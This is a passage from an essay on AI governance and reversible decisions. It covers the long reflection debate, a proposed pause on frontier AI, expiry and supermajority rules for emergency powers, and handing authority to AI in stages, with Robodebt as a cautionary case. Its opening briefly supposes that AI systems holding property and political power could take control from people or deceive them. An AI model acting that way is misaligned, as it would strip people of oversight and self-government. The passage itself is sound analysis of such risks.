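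Granting too many rights early could also be hard to reverse. AI systems with property and political power could more easily take control from people, although having lawful ways to pursue their aims might give them less reason to deceive anyone. One cheap precaution is to keep old models instead of deleting them, so that people can later study them and perhaps make amends for any mistreatment. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists.

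Nobody knows when AI advice will become trustworthy, so a leader could use the test to postpone any inconvenient decision. Whoever defers a decision should therefore state what evidence would show that the AI was ready to help, and set a date for deciding without the AI.

### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill have proposed a much longer delay, the "long reflection". Humanity would first reduce the risk of catastrophe to a very low level, then work out what is valuable before doing anything as permanent as settling the galaxy. Ord suggested spending centuries or more on this, and MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years. They argue that earlier generations were confident about moral views that now seem appalling, such as Aristotle's defence of slavery, and that people today probably hold some equally bad ones. If civilisation could last billions of years, even a very long delay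 would take up little of that time.

The economist Robin Hanson objected that someone would have to enforce the wait. Many small, ordinary changes add up within decades to something nobody could realistically reverse, so preventing irreversible change for centuries would take a powerful world government. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum discussion, also quotes his warning that people would grow used to a static world. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Felix Stocker adds that making the world safe enough to reflect might itself require irreversible choices, such as creating a global government.

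One reader suggested to Hanson that the reflection could forbid only changes that are impossible to reverse and allow those that are just hard to reverse. Hanson answered that the difference is one of difficulty, since almost nothing except extinction is strictly irreversible. His objection is strong against a plan to stop most change, but weaker against a ban on a few conspicuous acts, such as launching ships to other stars, because such a ban would need far less surveillance.

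Waiting would lead to deaths, as any delay to medical research does, and a civilisation confined to one solar system could lose everything in a single catastrophe. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that restricting physical progress could also damage people's ability to reason and make moral progress. *For A Deep Reflection* replies that better AI should improve people's decisions, so the largest ones are worth delaying until it does. This is a good argument for waiting while AI advice is improving quickly, but not for waiting another thousand years after it stops improving.

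*The Long (Self-)Correction* lists human failings that may persist even with AI assistance, including excessive optimism about partial solutions. People may also never agree. Two people can accept all the same facts and still disagree about whether a huge population of simple, happy minds is better than a small, varied one. Forethought's *Better Futures* considers trade and compromise among people with different values. For example, each person might get part of the galaxy, though this would work less well if one of them thought the other's plan was an atrocity.

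MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader goal, viatopia. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes this as a society that is on course for a very good future but has not decided what that future is. Such a society would face little risk of catastrophe, keep many options open and tend to settle debates in favor of the better arguments.

In *Idea*, MacAskill (2026) also proposes a much shorter pause. Once a panel of experts confirmed that an intelligence explosion had begun, the United States would stop frontier AI development for a month and call an international convention to govern what followed. One month is very little time, since the convention that wrote the US Constitution took almost four. The delegates would need drafts and trusted AI advisers before the month began.

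### Tools for keeping decisions open

An expiry date ends a power automatically unless someone renews it, so it fails when renewal becomes routine. After gunmen assassinated President Anwar Sadat in October 1981, Egypt declared a state of emergency that let the police detain people without charge and let special courts try civilians. A parliament dominated by the president's party kept renewing it, and it lasted until May 2012.

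South Africa's constitution makes a state of emergency harder to extend after the first extension. The emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. A simple majority can approve the first extension, for up to three months, but any later one needs 60%. Emergency powers for a government or company that has such AI could follow the same pattern, with much shorter periods. A company could write similar limits into its charter and have an outside body vote on extensions.

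Permanent acts should need a supermajority, a share of votes well above half. The share should be counted from all elected members, including any in prison, because leaders can otherwise reach the threshold by removing their opponents. In March 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without it, by more than the required two-thirds. The police had already arrested many of the Communist deputies, and the rest were in hiding or exile. The law was due to expire after four years, but by then the Nazis were the only party left to vote on renewing it.

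High thresholds can also cause paralysis. In the old Polish-Lithuanian parliament, a single deputy could end a session and cancel everything it had passed, and foreign powers bribed deputies to do so. Requiring fewer votes to stop an irreversible act than to start it would keep more options open. The threshold for starting could fall gradually, say from 80% to 60% over several decades, to prevent the endless wait that Hanson feared.

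A holder can also give AI authority in stages. The table shows how a government might do this for welfare claims.

| Stage | What the AI may do | What must happen before the next stage | How to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommend a decision to an official | Independent checks find it at least as accurate as officials | Officials stop using the advice |
| 2 | Approve claims, while officials handle refusals | A year passes without a rise in errors | Officials approve claims again |
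| 3 | Refuse claims, with a right of appeal to a person | Appeals succeed no more often than before | Officials reopen recent refusals |
| 4 | Propose new rules for the legislature to vote on | There is no further stage | The legislature repeals the rules |

Governments are tempted to skip stages to save money. In 2016, after a limited trial, Australia expanded a system later known as Robodebt, which used averaged income figures to accuse people of owing welfare money. The expansion removed most human checks, and cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The government wrongly pursued more than 400,000 people before accepting that the method was unlawful. Expanding an AI's authority should therefore require a vote, but officials should be able to reduce it at once.

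Each step needs a tested procedure for reversing it. The European Union has had a formal procedure for leaving since 2009, but no member had used it before Britain, which voted to leave in June 2016 and left in January 2020 after three extensions. A government or company could test its own procedure by switching the AI off for a day every few months and having people do the work. If each test takes longer than the last, or the staff who remember the old methods have left, the step is becoming irreversible even if the law still allows it to be reversed.

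### Commitments that should be hard to undo

Some people think keeping every decision open is a mistake. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it might be good to make some basic human rights last for a very long time, and that many groups would want to permanently ban any weapon that could destroy civilisation. A society that makes nothing permanent also leaves a future tyrant free to make their own rules permanent. Germany's 1949 constitution, for example, forbids any amendment that would abolish its protection of human dignity or its basic democratic principles.

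The American Constitution shows the danger of locking in a decision. It forbade any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. The people who wrote that clause thought they were protecting a legitimate interest, and enslaved people had no vote on it.

The case for making a rule permanent is stronger when a mistake in one direction would be much worse than in the other. Keeping a ban on engineered plagues for too long would do little harm, but ending it too soon could be catastrophic. This argument doesn't support a permanent rule about the best form of government. But countries can break even a good permanent ban. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no expiry date, but it also has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing it.

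AI could enforce such a ban far more strictly, perhaps even after every country that signed it came to regret it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest a middle course, in which an institution resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Sweden does something similar by requiring parliament to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. This prevents a leader from rushing a change through while still allowing later voters to make it.
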